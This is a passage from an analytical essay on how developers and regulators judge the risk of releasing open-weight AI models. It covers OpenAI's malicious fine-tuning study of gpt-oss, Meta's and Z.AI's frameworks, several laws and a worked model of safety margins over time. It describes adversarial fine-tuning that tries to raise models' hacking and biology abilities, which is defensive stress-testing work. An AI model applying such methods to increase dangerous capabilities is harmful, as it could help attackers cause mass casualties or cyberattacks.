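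The hacking training added almost nothing to the model's score on professional challenges, which stayed within the margin of error of the original's. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning promising approaches too early. Repeated attempts could help more. Wallace and colleagues estimate that 367 tries at each challenge would bring the success rate to 75 percent. An attacker searching published code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network would risk attracting attention.

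OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. Another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests, so OpenAI thought the release was unlikely to add much to what open models could already do.

### What the experiment left out

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same malicious training. As a partial substitute, they tested a research tool from the company Perplexity, apparently built on DeepSeek's R1. They acknowledge that they underestimated the rivals' worst-case abilities. The underestimate makes gpt-oss look more dangerous compared with its rivals than it probably was, so it doesn't weaken the argument that the release added little marginal risk. But it also means the open models already in circulation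 were probably more dangerous than their scores suggested.

The comparison depended heavily on its date. SecureBio had used R1-0528 as its open baseline, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss had generally done better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, so OpenAI tested both itself and found them competitive with the fine-tuned model. Epoch AI dates the July version of Qwen3 to July 25, eleven days before OpenAI published its study. If OpenAI had published a month or two earlier, it would have been defending the release of a model that seemed to be the best open model in biology.

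Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI relied more on comparisons with other models than it had for earlier releases because it could not meaningfully intervene after publishing the weights. This inability to intervene is also a reason to look further ahead, but they don't estimate when a better open model would replace gpt-oss, or how capable gpt-oss might be after a year or two of work by outside developers.

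A large budget does help developers test for some future risks. If the price of a given amount of training halves every year, a job that costs $4 million today will cost $500,000 in three years, so spending the larger sum now shows what a poorer attacker could do later. Using private methods helps in the same way, because outsiders may eventually work out similar ones. But neither shows what attackers could do with methods that nobody has invented yet. Wallace and colleagues also list existing methods that might have raised the scores further, such as dividing the work among several AI agents or doing more pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

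The test didn't cover much larger efforts either. OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review its methods. METR (2025) gives an example outside the agreed scope, in which a biology start-up, perhaps with no harmful intent, retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights.

Post-training nearly tripled Kimi K3's score for writing exploits when Moonshot left the security material in, which suggests how much a large effort can add. OpenAI's gains in hacking were too small to distinguish from noise. The tests are different, though, and gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which probably left less to gain. OpenAI's result therefore offers limited reassurance to a developer whose model has had little post-training.

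Outsiders can't calculate how long OpenAI's margin would last, because they don't know the threshold. METR recommended that OpenAI publish clear criteria for High and raised the matter again after the study came out. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. In the earlier formula, C + e + g(h) < T, the study provides evidence about C and some of g but does not give h or T. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days.

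The missing threshold matters most for the skill of finding errors in laboratory procedures. According to METR, o3 had already beaten expert scores on three of four biology tests, falling short only on the one about published procedures. A modest later gain in that skill might therefore matter more than a large gain elsewhere.

Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because small increases can add up across releases. They also say that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High capability. Comparing a new model with existing ones could then show only that the danger was already public.

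### What Meta and Z.AI have promised

Under the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, including other companies', to anticipate its risks and choose tests. But it judges many dangers against a world without advanced AI. For hacking, for instance, it considers whether a model could make a major attack much cheaper or faster than it would be in that world. Another company's release can't raise this baseline, so Meta can't dismiss a model's danger just because a better open model is available.

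When Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it commits to first training the model in the dangerous subject and looking for the upper limit of its abilities. It also takes into account the tools available in "the current ecosystem". Assuming current tools is reasonable for a closed model, which Meta can test again next year, but people may use an open model with better tools years later.

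Meta promises to update its published risk report if circumstances change enough to alter its assessment, for example after a major incident or when it opens the weights of a closed model. It also plans a new report if it adds tools that materially increase a model's dangerous abilities. Most of these triggers are changes Meta makes itself. An outsider's improvement could count as a change in circumstances, but Meta would have to find out about it. Meta also presumes that minor modifications leave a model's risk rating unchanged, even if they improve a dangerous skill. But with an open model, many people could each make a minor change that builds on the last.

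The promise to publish reports is an improvement, since *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta released Llama 4's weights without a public assessment under its first framework. But Meta may rarely need its rules for open weights, as *Life After Llama* describes the closed release of Muse Spark as a pivot away from Meta's role as the leading American champion of open weights.

Z.AI does publish its best models. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI comes closer to requiring a long horizon, though it doesn't name one. Tse and colleagues allow full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and modified versions. They want testers to assume that some of the people modifying the model have resources comparable to the developer's, a much more demanding assumption than OpenAI's seven-figure budget.

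Tse and colleagues also ask developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. As at Meta, the developer makes most of these changes. If a model turns out to be too dangerous after its weights are public, hosting sites and others have to respond.

| Source | Horizon | Compared with | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
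| Wallace and colleagues | None | o3 and three open models from 2025 | Not addressed, as this was a single experiment |
| Meta | None in its testing rules | Similar models, and a world without advanced AI | After major changes, or when opening a closed model |
| Tse and colleagues | None | Existing tools and closed models | After a material change by the developer |

Developers have released many open models without visible testing of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025) that Meta and DeepSeek did not visibly stop to consider malicious fine-tuning when they released new models.

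Zhang suggests that developers specify the attacker they have in mind before testing, including the attacker's skill, money and time horizon. That time horizon describes the attacker, so developers would still need to add a date. The same attacker with the same budget could do more with the model in 2029 than in 2026.

### What the law requires

According to Zhang, governments have mostly required transparency rather than specific technical measures. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they govern and reduce risks. Under such a rule, the company decides how long the margin should be.

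Developers who follow the European Union's voluntary code are expected to keep testing a model during its life. *Beyond the Binary* explains that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor, the code emphasises pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to people who build on the models. Some later gains also become someone else's responsibility because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a person or company that significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks becomes its "provider" under the EU's rules. That would help with the biology start-up in METR's example, but an anonymous hobbyist is much less likely to comply.

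California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have assigned responsibility for a modified model according to the cost of the modification. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model within the bill's scope would have become the developer of the new version. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care over smaller modifications too. That duty would have covered changes made by OpenAI's imagined attacker, who has a seven-figure budget. A limit based on cost doesn't expire when a newer model appears, but a fixed sum buys more computing each year.

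In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring the risks of open weights instead of restricting their release at that time. Zhang cites its report, along with later work by AISI, as official recognition that restricting the release of the most advanced open models is one of the strongest safeguards. But Zhang finds no clear procedure for deciding when to restrict a release.

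China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* reports that they focus mainly on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Tse and colleagues report that a national standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to specify prohibited uses and tell users about their security responsibilities. As these sources describe them, neither measure sets a period over which developers must account for a model's later improvement.

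### Three horizons for one model

In the earlier example, model O scores 100 at release and gains a point a month for a year. Its developer expects the better model S in month 5, and serious harm becomes feasible at 108. The developer's margin could cover only the 5 points O gains by the time S is due, the 9 points it gains by a cautious late date such as month 9, or all 12 points that people will ever add.

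The score at release plus the allowance has to stay below 108, so each rule sets a different limit on the release score. The last column below estimates how much sooner a longer horizon would start blocking new models. It assumes that open models keep improving at the recent pace of a little over 9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and that a point in the example equals one on that index.

| Gains covered | Points allowed | Score at release must be below | Strongest permitted model reaches 108 | Blocking starts sooner by |
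|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until S is due, in month 5 | 5 | 103 | Just after month 5 | – |
| Until a cautious date, month 9 | 9 | 99 | Just after month 9 | About 5 months |
| For the model's lifetime | 12 | 96 | Never, if 12 points is the true limit | About 9 months |

Of the three rules, O passes only the five-month one. That rule works if S arrives on time and can replace O for the people who would misuse it. A model that barely passes reaches the danger level soon after month 5, so even a short delay to S would matter. In Epoch AI's data, if a successor has to be at least three points better, five of the 18 completed waits lasted more than five months.

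A nine-month margin would have covered all 18 waits, the longest of which was 272 days. It would still be too short if open releases stopped, or if each new model was too large for the same users to run. Some people with weak computers may have waited at least 41 months for a substitute for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The lifetime rule doesn't depend on S, so it is the natural choice for someone who counts absolute risk. Its weakness is that the developer has to estimate all future improvement. Suppose O had scored 95 and passed, but in the third year somebody invented a technique worth another 5 points. O would then reach 112.

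The longer rules can also keep a useful model from the public without making anyone safer. If O's developer withholds O and S arrives in month 5 as expected, people have gone five months without O's weights, and the danger arrives at the same time as if O had been released. But S scores 112, so it would also fail all three rules. O's developer can expect S to be released only if S's developer is less careful or uses a higher threshold.

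How much delay is worth accepting depends on how likely S is to be late and how bad the harm would be. Suppose there is a probability p that S arrives in month 15 instead of month 5. Releasing O brings the danger forward by seven months if S is late and not at all if it is on time, or by 7p months on average. Withholding O deprives the public of its weights for an average of 5 + 10p months. If each month of earlier danger does harm H, and each month of access to the weights does good B, withholding O is better when

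7p × H > (5 + 10p) × B.

The monthly harm has to be about 8.6 times the monthly benefit if the chance that S is late is 10 percent, and about 73 times if the chance is 1 percent. The harm from a pandemic might well be large enough, since Greenblatt's guess of 100,000 expected deaths a year is more than 8,000 a month. A developer might therefore choose a long horizon for biological weapons and a shorter one for harms that are less severe or easier to repair.

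Less benefit is lost if people can use O through its developer's interface in the meantime. B is then only the extra value of having the weights, for example to researchers who study the model's inner workings or hospitals that can't send patient records to another company.

### Publishing only after a better open model exists

A fourth option is to keep O's weights private until S is available. Elon Musk's xAI has published the weights of older Grok models after moving on to newer ones. In the example, O's developer would offer the model through its own interface for five months and then publish the weights. Even after another year of improvement, O would reach only 112, the score S had on arrival, so its later gains would never raise the open frontier.

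The developer no longer has to predict when S will arrive. It can fine-tune both models and check whether S can replace O for the dangerous task on hardware that likely misusers have. It can also test O with any tools and training methods that have appeared during the wait, and so measure some of the improvement it would have had to forecast at the start.

OpenAI got part of this benefit with gpt-oss. *Beyond the Binary* reports that the company delayed the release for safety reasons, and that Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during its tests, which strengthened the case that gpt-oss added little risk. Meta could deliberately do the same with Muse Spark, because open models have probably caught up with it since April. Meta would have to update its risk report before publishing the weights.

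A company's newer model does not replace its older open model if the newer one remains closed, so the relevant comparison for an old Grok model is with other developers' open models, not with the latest Grok.

Waiting also does less to prevent harms that don't require the best model, such as fake sexual images, because O may run on cheaper hardware than S.

This option also can't work for every developer, because if they all waited for a better open model, nobody would publish one. A developer that waits relies on another company to go first. If that company's model, S, is the first open model above the danger threshold, its release makes the harm possible whether or not O ever comes out.
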